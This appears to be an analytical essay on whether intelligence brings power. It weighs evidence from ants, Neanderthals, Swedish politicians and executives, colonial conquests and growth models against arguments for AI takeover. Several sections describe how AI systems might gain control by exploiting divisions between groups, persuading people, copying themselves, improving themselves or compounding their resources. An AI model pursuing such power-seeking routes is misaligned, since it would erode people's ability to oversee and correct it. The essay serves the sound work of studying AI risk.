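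The fungus has no brain, whereas frogs have at least a limited ability to learn. It spread because it multiplies quickly and infects many species, and because people unintentionally helped it by shipping infected amphibians around the world. Like the bacteria that cause human epidemics, it is a threat even though it has no collective agency.

### Ants that stop fighting each other

Invasive ants can harm much more intelligent animals by cooperating in large numbers. Yellow crazy ants, which people accidentally brought to Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, formed huge colonies and killed millions of the island's red land crabs. On Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, the same species sprayed nesting seabirds with acid that could blind them. A seabird is far more intelligent than an ant, but it has no good defence against thousands of them around its nest.

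Some of the best research on how such colonies succeed is on the Argentine ant. In its native range, neighbouring colonies often fight. In many places where people have introduced it, ants from distant nests treat each other as nestmates and form a *supercolony*. Tatiana Giraud and colleagues described one in 2002 that ran for about 6,000 km along the coasts of southern Europe. In a 1998 experiment, David Holway and colleagues placed laboratory colonies next to either friendly or hostile neighbours of the same species. Colonies with friendly neighbours lost fewer ants, gathered more food and produced more young.

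This is better evidence about cooperation than a comparison between species, because the ants on both sides were about equally capable as individuals. It partly supports the claim that collective agency makes a species dangerous, but the advantage came largely from numbers. Ants that don't fight each other can raise more workers, and these can overwhelm the native ants. A supercolony also doesn't act as a whole. Ants from one nest may follow a shared trail to food, but nests in Italy and Spain don't coordinate, and they cooperate only in that their ants wouldn't fight if they met. The ants show that cooperation within a species can make it much more destructive, but not that this requires shared plans. The fungus shows that fast reproduction can make a species destructive without any cooperation.

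Neither Argentine ants nor crazy ants can work out why they are failing. Argentine ant populations in New Zealand collapsed at many sites without treatment, and the ants could do nothing about it. People eradicated the crazy ants on Johnston Atoll after about ten years of trying different baits and checking the results. This fits the long-run half of the two-step argument, in which intelligence lets a species find ways around its own weaknesses, but here again only humans did so.

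### Why did Neanderthals disappear?

Neanderthals are the closest comparison with modern humans. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and had brains about as large as ours. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading through Europe. If they were less intelligent than *Homo sapiens*, they are a second case of a more intelligent species displacing a less intelligent one. Otherwise, *Homo sapiens* must have had some other advantage or been lucky.

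The case for a cognitive gap between Neanderthals and modern humans draws on archaeology and anatomy. Thomas Wynn and Frederick Coolidge argued that Neanderthals were skilled craftsmen but had slightly less working memory, which would have made it harder to plan and invent. Neanderthal skulls are longer, lower and less round than ours, so their brains probably had different proportions too. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the usual modern human version of the gene TKTL1 leads to more of the cells that make neurons than the Neanderthal version does. But Roberto Herai and colleagues pointed out the next year that some living people carry the Neanderthal version. Extra neurons in a developing brain also would not by themselves show that adults thought differently.

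Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the archaeological half of this case in 2014 and found it unconvincing. Researchers had often compared Neanderthals with modern humans who lived much later and had better technology. This is a bit like calling the Victorians less intelligent than us because they had no computers. Neanderthals seemed similar in ability to modern humans of their own time. They hunted large, dangerous animals, ate a varied diet, used pigments, and made glue from birch bark to attach stone points to handles. Villa and Roebroeks thought that interbreeding and gradual absorption better explained their disappearance, and most people outside Africa still have a small percentage of Neanderthal DNA.

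Neanderthals may also have died out simply because there were too few of them. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals, using data from living hunter-gatherers and assuming no competition from modern humans. They included inbreeding, the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population, and random variation in births, deaths and the sex ratio. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population, but the three problems together could wipe out a population of any size they modelled within 10,000 years.

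Genetic evidence since then has made the small-population explanation more plausible. In 2022, Laurits Skov and colleagues analysed the remains of Neanderthals in Siberia and concluded that their community probably had only 10 to 20 people. Two years later, Ludovic Slimak and colleagues described a late Neanderthal from France whose lineage had apparently exchanged no genes with other known Neanderthals for about 50,000 years, even though some lived fairly close by.

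However, Neanderthals had survived in small numbers for a very long time, and a model without modern humans can't explain why they disappeared shortly after modern humans arrived. The newcomers might only have had to take some of the best hunting grounds, leaving the remaining Neanderthal groups too far apart to find mates. Population size may also depend on cognition, since people who are better at keeping up ties with strangers can maintain larger networks. The evidence best supports an advantage for the larger, better-connected population. This fits the claim about collective agency but leaves open whether individual *Homo sapiens* were any cleverer.

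### Does intelligence matter only above a threshold?

Defenders of the second species argument can accept that intelligence brings little dominance among most animals and reply that it brings dominance only above a certain threshold. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argued that the animals in the counterexamples all have so little intelligence that other traits, such as size or speed of breeding, matter more. Others suggested that the threshold might be the ability to build shelters and store food, or to make weapons better than any animal's natural ones, for which a bow and arrow might be enough. The reply easily explains the leopard example, because a chimpanzee can't make anything that reliably kills a leopard from a distance.

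Anyone can place the threshold just below modern humans after seeing the results, so a real test has to define it by something observable and then look at every species that crossed it. Weapons alone don't seem to be enough, since Neanderthals had spears and large brains but, as noted earlier, did not cause animal extinctions on the scale that *Homo sapiens* did. One could move the threshold up to large social networks or better technology, but then it is no longer clearly a threshold of intelligence.

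Fossils can help show whether human power over other species rose suddenly or gradually. In 2020, Søren Faurby and colleagues examined the decline of large carnivores in East Africa over the past four million years. Extinctions rose with the brain size of human ancestors and with changes in vegetation, but not with changes in temperature or rainfall. If early humans were responsible, perhaps by stealing kills, they had some power over other species long before modern brains evolved, and there was no sharp threshold. But tools and social groups may have developed over the same period, so the link with brain size could be due to those instead.

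Islands provide a cleaner test because we can compare them before and after people arrived. In 2021, Julien Louys and colleagues studied every island known to have had humans or their relatives during the Ice Age. They found no general link between these early arrivals and extinctions, even where the arrivals were *Homo sapiens*. Clear damage to island wildlife came mostly within the last 12,000 years, as technology, travel and population grew. The people who did that damage had much the same brains as the first *Homo sapiens* to reach an island, so a threshold in individual intelligence can't explain why the later people did more harm.

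## Among humans, does power go to the most intelligent?

Natural history offers few cases of one species dominating others, but millions of people have taken intelligence tests, and researchers can check which of them went on to gain power. In the May 2026 essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he said it was the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that by his own definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. He suspects that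 extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having enough authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, give people the wrong idea about power because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. Diplomacy players start with roughly equal armies, but a president starts with a real army that a brilliant strategist outside office doesn't have.

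Patel applies this to AI systems, which developers currently make smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding. He thinks skill at such tasks has little to do with power. He accepts that AI could seek power, since a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by normal capitalist means, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

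He is probably right about presidents, but coding is a less reassuring example than he suggests. People in authority have to get other people to act, whereas a good programmer can make thousands of machines act without asking anyone, and can break into a bank's computers without having the bank's trust.

One reader asked Patel whether someone with an IQ of 70, a score only about 2% of people fall below, could become president. The answer is presumably no, so power may require a good deal of intelligence even if it doesn't go to the most intelligent.

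Grace made similar observations in 2022. People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives seem to be smarter than average, but not radically smarter. Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test, "isn't a major force in the world". The Mensa example is weak because its members may have joined to socialize, and many powerful people who would qualify never apply.

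Grace also notices that many people who become hugely successful through cognitive skill do it by displaying that skill, like writers and comedians. Scientists and engineers use theirs to make decisions about the world, and they less often become rich and famous. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, she would expect people to be rewarded at least as well for using it strategically as for displaying it. She allows that the difference might only reflect which fields happen to have winner-takes-all markets. A comedian can entertain ten million people with one recording, while an engineer has to design each bridge separately.

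### Swedish politicians and chief executives

Sweden has unusually good data for testing these impressions. For decades, nearly all Swedish men went through a two-day military assessment at about age 18. They took a written test of reasoning, and psychologists interviewed them to judge traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Researchers can link the results to later records of jobs and income.

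Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, did this for men born between 1951 and 1980. Both scores run from 1 to 9, and the average man scored 5.1 on the cognitive test and 5.3 for leadership. The averages for selected occupations in 2011 were:

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for local councils who lost | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Local councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
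| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Swedish politicians in higher offices scored higher on the cognitive test. Over six elections from 1991 to 2010, mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the population, and members of parliament 0.84. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of parliament did better than about 80% of men, a bigger advantage than Grace's description suggests. But doctors and economists scored higher still, and they don't govern the country. This may be partly because economists scored well below members of parliament on leadership.

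Family background can explain only part of why politicians score higher than the general population on cognitive tests. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own siblings, the gap in scores was still 70% as large as the gap with the general population. The politicians' parents also had roughly the same spread of incomes as everyone else. Intelligence, or something closely associated with it, seems to help people win office in Sweden. The leadership score is harder to interpret, because psychologists interviewed for leadership only men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test, and they saw the result before each interview.

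Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same military records to study business. Their data covered 1.3 million men, of whom about 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in the psychologists' assessment. He was also taller than 74% of them. Patel's joke about height therefore doesn't hold for these executives, although an extra centimetre of height predicted becoming a chief executive about as strongly as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

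When Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, the median large-company chief executive was ahead of 95% of men. For every man who ran a large company, more than 100 other men in corporate management had a better combination of traits than that median executive but didn't run one. With so few top jobs, most able managers would miss out however companies chose. But companies can't have chosen on these traits alone, because then nearly all the executives would have come from the top 1%. Some of the other managers may not have wanted the job. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, denies that intelligence brings any wish to dominate, and these data don't show whether the others lacked the desire for power or the ability to get it.

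The traits explain even less about pay. In the study, chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as men outside the high-skill professions, and still earned 9.7 times as much after accounting for the three traits. Heirs can also become chief executives through family ties. Founders and heirs who ran their family's company had cognitive scores about half a standard deviation lower than chief executives of companies that no family controlled.

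### Do the highest earners have the highest scores?

Income measures power imperfectly, since a cabinet minister may earn less than a banker, but money can buy a wide range of outcomes. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) examined the test scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. According to a summary by Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between occupations such as doctor, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability. The researchers thought that luck probably plays a major role at the top, along with the social environment someone was born into (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

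Data from neighbouring countries contradict the levelling off. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes the abstract of a paper by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö, who studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Ability rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners. The top 1% of earners scored on average one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%.

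*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an early draft, applied the Swedish method as closely as possible to the Finnish data and still found no plateau. Among the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had the highest possible score on a nine-point scale, whereas in Sweden the share with the highest score fell steeply among the top few per cent of earners. Terviö had expected his data to understate the slope at the top, because the Finnish records replace the highest wages with a single typical value. He called the difference between the countries a mystery.

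Even in Finland, the average man in the top 1% of earners had a cognitive score at only about the 80th percentile. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö also found almost no men with the lowest scores among the top earners, so a low score, such as an IQ of 70, nearly rules out the highest incomes. A high score doesn't guarantee a high income, since some high-scoring men earned very little.

A reader of Grace's article objected that most studies measure IQ only up to about 130, while the people with the most money and power may be well above that. The Swedish test has this weakness, because its highest score covers the top 4% of men and can't separate the very intelligent from the exceptionally intelligent. But in Finland most top earners didn't reach even that score, so exceptional intelligence can't explain the group as a whole.

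### Can a leader be too clever?

In 2017, John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton reported that very high intelligence might even be a disadvantage for leaders. They gave an intelligence test to 379 mid-level managers at multinational companies and asked colleagues to rate the managers' leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120, then fell.

Simonton had predicted this pattern in 1985. He proposed that followers want a leader who solves problems better than they do, but stop following one they can't understand. He put the ideal at about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. A group with an average IQ of 100 would do best with a leader at about 118, and a group averaging 115 with one at about 133.

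The ratings measure what colleagues thought of a manager, not what the manager achieved. Someone with an IQ of 140 might make better decisions and get little credit for them. Few people score far above 120, so the estimate of the decline also depends on a small part of the sample. The result supports Patel's view that power depends on other people's willingness to cooperate. Whether the result applies to AI is less clear, since a machine could learn to explain itself at whatever level its listeners prefer, and might not need human followers if it could work with copies of itself.

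### Are clever groups made up of clever people?

The short-run step of the argument is about groups, so it matters whether intelligent people form capable groups. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues published two studies of 699 people, who worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as individuals do on different parts of an IQ test. A single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for more than 40% of the variation between groups.

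This factor correlated only weakly with the average IQ of a group's members and with the IQ of its cleverest member. It tended to be higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and in groups where everyone spoke about equally often.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got nearly the opposite result in 2017. In three studies of 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no clear difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined earlier data the same year and thought the support for a single common factor was weak. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied with an analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the common factor again, and reported that how well members worked together predicted it better than members' individual skill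 did. Some of the original researchers took part, so independent replications would be more persuasive.

Individual intelligence probably helps groups more than the 2010 paper suggested, but how much more is still uncertain. The experiments also provide little evidence about collective agency, because the experimenters chose the goals, supplied the materials and brought everyone into the same room. Outside a laboratory, groups often fail before they start a task, because nobody can agree on what to do or get the others to turn up.

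A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that AI might avoid this difficulty. Thousands of nearly identical copies that shared the same goals and were much more capable than people might together have the power that humans get only through authority and trust. This is a good reply if the copies do share goals, because they wouldn't have to win one another's loyalty as politicians do. They would still have to persuade or bypass any people who controlled the money and machinery.

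### National test scores

Patel also draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argued in his 2015 book *Hive Mind* that a nation's average test score matters far more to its prosperity than a person's own score matters to theirs. In earlier work with Joel Schneider, Jones estimated that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages. On that basis, the direct effect of intelligence on what workers produce would explain about a sixth of the inequality in income between countries. National scores correlate with national income much more strongly than this. Jones attributes much of the rest to the effects of people's intelligence on others. He argues that more intelligent groups save more, cooperate more and can use production methods in which one person's mistake ruins everyone's work.

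Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor. Trevithick's talent gave him little power, but Patel argues that having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

The national data are much worse than the Swedish data. Many studies rely on figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002. They had test results for 81 countries and estimated scores for 104 others from similar or neighbouring countries. Some of the samples were tiny or unrepresentative. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies and found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many samples with higher scores, which made their averages too low. Jones also uses international school tests, which have better samples but partly measure how good a country's schools are.

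Even accurate scores wouldn't show the direction of causation. Rich countries can afford better food, healthcare and schools, all of which can raise test scores. In many countries average scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. There are no IQ scores for eighteenth-century Britain, and historians also credit cheap coal, high wages and naval power. Jones's idea that intelligence benefits groups through cooperation is plausible, but the national figures are weak evidence for it.

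### Cortés and Pizarro

In more dramatic historical cases, small groups have gained power over large ones. In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. He thought this made it less implausible that an AI system with modest advantages could take over.

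Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men in 1532 when he captured Atahualpa, the ruler of an Inca empire of perhaps ten million people. Both Spanish forces had steel weapons, horses and guns. Pizarro could also learn from Cortés's conquest, while Atahualpa had never dealt with Europeans.

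These numbers leave out most of the people who fought. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had roughly 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities, which had their own reasons to want the Aztecs gone. He had done badly without allies. In June 1520, the Aztecs drove him out of the city and killed hundreds of his men. Before he returned, smallpox killed much of the city's population and a newly chosen emperor. In Peru, an epidemic may already have killed the previous Inca ruler. His sons fought a civil war over the succession, and Pizarro arrived just as it was ending. Many groups under Inca rule then joined the Spaniards.

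Kokotajlo's third case partly answers the point about disease. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515 without the help of a comparable epidemic. But he took ports, not large inland states, so his conquests are weaker evidence for the argument. Famous conquests also make small expeditions look more formidable than they usually were. In 1528, for example, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four survived.

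Allies are only a partial objection, because finding them is one way to become powerful. Cortés was good at exploiting divisions between people who knew the country far better than he did, and an AI system could exploit divisions between companies or governments in the same way. The precedents therefore give some support to the short-run step, since small groups that act together can topple much larger, divided states. They give less support to the claim about intelligence, because nothing suggests that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, and their other advantages can explain much of what happened.

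### Would the same argument condemn corporations?

Grace tests the broader argument for existential risk from AI by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". In her version, corporations are goal-directed, it is hard to give them exactly the goals that people would want, and they are far more capable than any one person, so they are likely to take control of the future from humanity. Corporations do cause real problems, but few people expect them to take control in this way. Grace concludes that the argument leaves something out.

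She considers three possible replies: corporations consist of people, who can hold them back; they may not be intelligent enough to take over; or they may not be coherent enough. Any of these might be true, she says, but then anyone making the argument about AI has to state the condition and show that AI doesn't meet it.

The first reply is the most convincing. A company that wanted to do something monstrous would need many employees to go along, and some would refuse, resign or tell a journalist. A firm staffed by AI systems might not have this safeguard, which makes Patel's automated firms more worrying than today's companies. The point about intelligence is somewhat convincing too. A company can divide a problem among thousands of people, but someone still has to understand each piece, and a company has trouble producing an idea that nobody in it could have had. Companies are also less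 coherent than a single mind, since sales and engineering may want different things. But this doesn't clearly distinguish companies from AI, because a large collection of AI systems might disagree as well.

The comparison also makes corporations look safer than they have been. The East India Company began as a trading company in 1600. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of more than 200,000 men and governed much of India, until the British government took over in 1858. It had investors and employees like any other company, but its charter and later agreements let it raise troops, wage war and collect taxes. Modern companies are less dangerous partly because governments don't let them do these things, so it also matters whether AI systems could gain similar rights or own property.

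### Are people too similar for the test to work?

The main reply to this evidence is that people differ much less in intelligence than species do. The Swedish data compare politicians and doctors only with other humans, whereas a chimpanzee would have no chance of becoming mayor. If the differences between people are comparatively tiny, other advantages could easily outweigh them, even if a much larger difference in intelligence would be decisive.

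The statistics behind this reply are sound. Suppose someone's power is the sum of their intelligence and everything else, such as money, looks and luck, and that everything else varies three times as much as intelligence does. The correlation between intelligence and power would then be only about 0.3. Someone one standard deviation more intelligent than average would gain one point of power, while luck and money would routinely add or subtract three. But a mind 30 standard deviations above average would gain 30 points, which hardly anyone could make up with luck. Intelligence could therefore correlate only weakly with power among people and still give a far more intelligent machine an enormous advantage over them.

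But the example assumes that each extra step of intelligence adds the same amount of power, and studies of humans can't establish that this holds beyond the human range. The Swedish earnings data and the study of managers suggest the gains may shrink or even reverse, while the Finnish and Norwegian data suggest they may grow.

Grace rejects the premise that people are nearly identical in ability, citing chess. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart. Grace uses guesses from an online forum to put the gap between random moves and amateur play at 400 to 2,800 points, so the range among humans may be as large as that gap. Progress in computer chess also suggests a wide human range. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't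 beat the world champion until 1997. If human players were all nearly the same, programs should have passed from the weakest to the strongest much sooner.

Chess shows that human performance can vary a great deal on a single task. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because much of the difference between a grandmaster and a beginner comes from years of practice. Both could learn the rules in an afternoon, and no chimpanzee has ever learned them. People might still be close together on a scale that measured what a creature can learn at all. A defender of the narrow-range reply therefore needs a measure that, unlike chess ratings, covers both people and other species.

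The studies of politicians and executives are most informative about an AI system only slightly more intelligent than the people around it. Such a system would probably gain less from its intelligence than from its money, allies or position. We can learn little from these studies about a system far more intelligent than everyone else, because nobody in them had such an advantage. Perhaps the largest intelligence gap most people see among humans is between adults and toddlers. Adults have almost complete control over toddlers, but they are also bigger, own the home and have the law on their side.

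## Does greater intelligence turn into control over time?

An AI system far more intelligent than people would start without most of the advantages that adults have over toddlers. It would own nothing, have no legal rights and run on machines that people could switch off. The long-run step of the two-step argument is that intelligence would help it overcome these weaknesses. Why it might want to is a separate question.

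### From intelligence to power

The most obvious way for intelligence to turn into control is through better planning. A trader who correctly predicts a copper shortage can buy early and sell at a profit. But a plan can only use resources that the planner has or can borrow, so the same prediction might be worth millions to a bank and nothing to someone with no money or credit.

New technology can bring larger gains, because it allows things that no plan could achieve with the old tools. To gain an advantage over others, the inventor still has to get the invention built and keep others from using it. Grace expects moderately superhuman AI systems to mostly sell their intellectual work, as human households do, instead of accumulating private knowledge. Their inventions would then help everyone, including people who want to keep AI under control.

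Persuasion lets a party use resources that belong to others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI systems to exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently than the algorithms that already make online content addictive. Grace imagines that much better advertisements would soon meet much better "immune responses". Kulveit and colleagues also write of cultural "antibodies", but fear that new forms of manipulation would arrive faster than societies could develop resistance. Email fraud gives some support to both views. Most people have learned to ignore emails from supposed princes offering money, but this took years, and fraudsters have since moved on to more convincing stories.

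Fast learning matters most when circumstances keep changing. If one side revises its tactics every hour and the other every month, the slower side will usually be preparing for a situation that has already passed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems can work without tiring. An AI system that earned enough to rent more computers could also run more copies of itself to do more work, which a person can't do however much they earn.

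An AI system might also improve its own abilities, then use them to improve itself further. Grace notes that such a feedback loop can run at almost any speed, since technology already helps to improve technology. Suppose a system makes itself 10% better, then 5%, then 2.5%, with each gain half the last. It will never become more than about 21% better, however many rounds it completes. If every gain is 10%, it will be about twice as good after seven rounds and more than 13,000 times as good after a hundred. So the case for rapid self-improvement depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find and how long each round takes.

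### Power that nobody has to seize

Ngo distinguishes three ways in which AI systems might end up with too much power. They might seek it as an instrumental goal (a means to something else), seek it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming for it, for example because people gave it to them. An AI system that traded shares very well could accumulate power without understanding how its trading affected society.

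Ngo mostly left this last possibility aside, but Kulveit and colleagues built a scenario on it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, people will have less of both kinds of influence.

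In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas are paid to supply it, and because the customer earns a wage too. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode this arrangement. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers more reason to automate. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early stages might look beneficial.

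States could change in a similar way. Governments that live mainly on oil money often pay less attention to citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and taxes on AI profits might have the same effect. Human police and soldiers can refuse orders, but automated forces might not. In culture, harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limited how much they could harm those followers and still survive. AI systems that could spread ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

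Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one of these systems could keep the others in check. For example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would deal with poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profit from automation could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and no single decisive event.

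In the milder of two possible outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which have better means of making and sharing art than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford necessities.

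This route to human disempowerment may not require AI to be more intelligent than people. A firm may replace a clerk with a machine that does the job slightly worse if the machine is much cheaper. The second species argument assumes a more intelligent newcomer, so it could leave out one way people might lose control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this one leave out conflict. He says the feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, as though society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of what AI is about to do could cause political upheaval before AI has done it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

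He is probably right that the transition would not be smooth, but opposition doesn't always succeed. In the 1810s the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods. The government sent in troops, and mechanization continued. Public opposition did help to slow nuclear power in several countries. Strikes are most effective while employers still need workers, but in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, if wages rise at first, that is also when workers have the least reason to strike.

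The comparison with oil states isn't conclusive either. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But it still taxes its citizens heavily and relies on their work, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need them.

### Why would the cleverer party gain ground?

Suppose Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David has more money, allies and social standing. Grace asks why anyone should expect Charlotte to win out over time. She identifies two theories behind the idea and finds both questionable. One is that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share later. The other is that the more intelligent party will gain ground even if its rival has more of everything else. The theories conflict in this case, because the first favours David and the second favours Charlotte.

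Whether Charlotte catches up depends on how fast each side's resources grow, which a simple model can illustrate. Its numbers are invented, but they show what the answer depends on. The ratio of AI-held to human-held resources after t years is:

A(t) / H(t) = (A₀ / H₀) × e^((gA − gH)t)

- A is the quantity of resources that AI systems control, and A₀ is the quantity at the start.
- H and H₀ are the same for humans.
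- gA and gH are the yearly growth rates of the two sides, compounded continuously.

AI systems might begin with a very small share of the thinking that serves their own goals. Grace points out that what matters is how much thinking they do in total and how much of it serves those goals. If they did a tenth of the world's cognitive labour, a fifth of that was goal-directed, and a twentieth of the goal-directed part served their own goals, that would be 0.1% of the world's cognitive labour. Suppose they also start with 0.1% of the world's resources. To match everyone else's resources, theirs must grow 999-fold relative to everyone else's. The time this takes is ln(999), or about 6.9, divided by the difference in growth rates.

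| AI share at the start | Growth rates | Time until AI holds half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | AI 10 points faster | about 69 years |
| 0.1% | AI 50 points faster | about 14 years |
| 0.0001% | AI 10 points faster | about 138 years |
| 0.1% | Humans 3%; AI earns 13% and keeps half | about 197 years |
| 0.1% | Humans 3%; AI earns 13% and keeps a fifth | never |

The starting share matters little, since cutting it to a thousandth only doubles the wait. The share of their earnings that AI systems keep matters far more. If they earn 13% a year on their resources but keep only a fifth of that, their resources grow by 2.6% a year, more slowly than the humans' 3%, and they keep falling further behind. They would have to keep more than about 23% of their earnings to gain ground. So even if intelligence brings higher earnings, the result can depend on a rule about who owns them.

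Growth of this kind is also easy to overlook. With a lead of 10 points, AI systems would still hold only about 9% of all resources after 46 years, but they would hold half 23 years later and about 91% 23 years after that. If human resources grew by 3% a year, people would be nearly eight times as rich as at the start by the time AI systems held half. People would have more power, because they could bring about a wider range of outcomes, but they might have less control, because AI systems would have more resources to use in any conflict with them.

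The model's biggest assumption is that the lead lasts for decades. Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway beat the American stock market by an average of almost 10 percentage points a year between 1965 and 2024, yet by the end it made up less than 2% of the market. Much of its lead came in the early decades, when it was small enough for a few good investments to make a large difference. AI systems might likewise run short of profitable work as they grow. Another assumption is that people don't react by taxing, seizing or switching off what the AI side has.

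Finally, the model treats all AI systems as a single party. If a million rival systems held half of the world's resources between them, each might have little control. But an organized minority can sometimes control far more than its share, as when a shareholder with 20% of a company runs it because nobody else owns more than 1%.

### How much room is there above humans?

Higher growth requires AI systems to do valuable things better or more cheaply than people can. *Headroom* is how far performance at a task could exceed the human best. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful person already plays it perfectly. Grace suggests that forks have very little, since a handle with prongs already provides perhaps 95% of the value any fork could. A brilliant designer could work for years without making a fork twice as good.

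Other tasks leave little room for improvement because they are too hard. In weather forecasting, small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. If the errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings make an error about a thousand times larger. Human affairs may be similar. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

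The prediction about persuasion offers less protection than it seems to, because a persuader seeking power can often ask for things that seem to be in the listener's interest, such as permission to manage a budget more efficiently. Clever planners can also sometimes work around unpredictability. Nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead, but people build roofs, and an AI system could likewise choose plans that work whatever happens.

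Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, and gives reasons to expect it in particular areas. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was perhaps predictable that machines would outdo them at arithmetic. People also reuse mental machinery for tasks it didn't evolve for. Grace notices that she seems to rely on her intuitions about water when she thinks about macroeconomics. A mind built for the task might do much better.

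Even a small advantage can be valuable in a contest, because the winner only has to be better than the opponent. Grace adds that the winner may take only what the loser had, and that if brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers, the courts might stay much as they were. A commenter on her essay replied that an AI system only slightly better at business could out-compete most people almost at once. The commenter is right that small advantages can matter, but the predicted speed seems too fast, since customers, contracts and reputations protect established firms from slightly better rivals for years.

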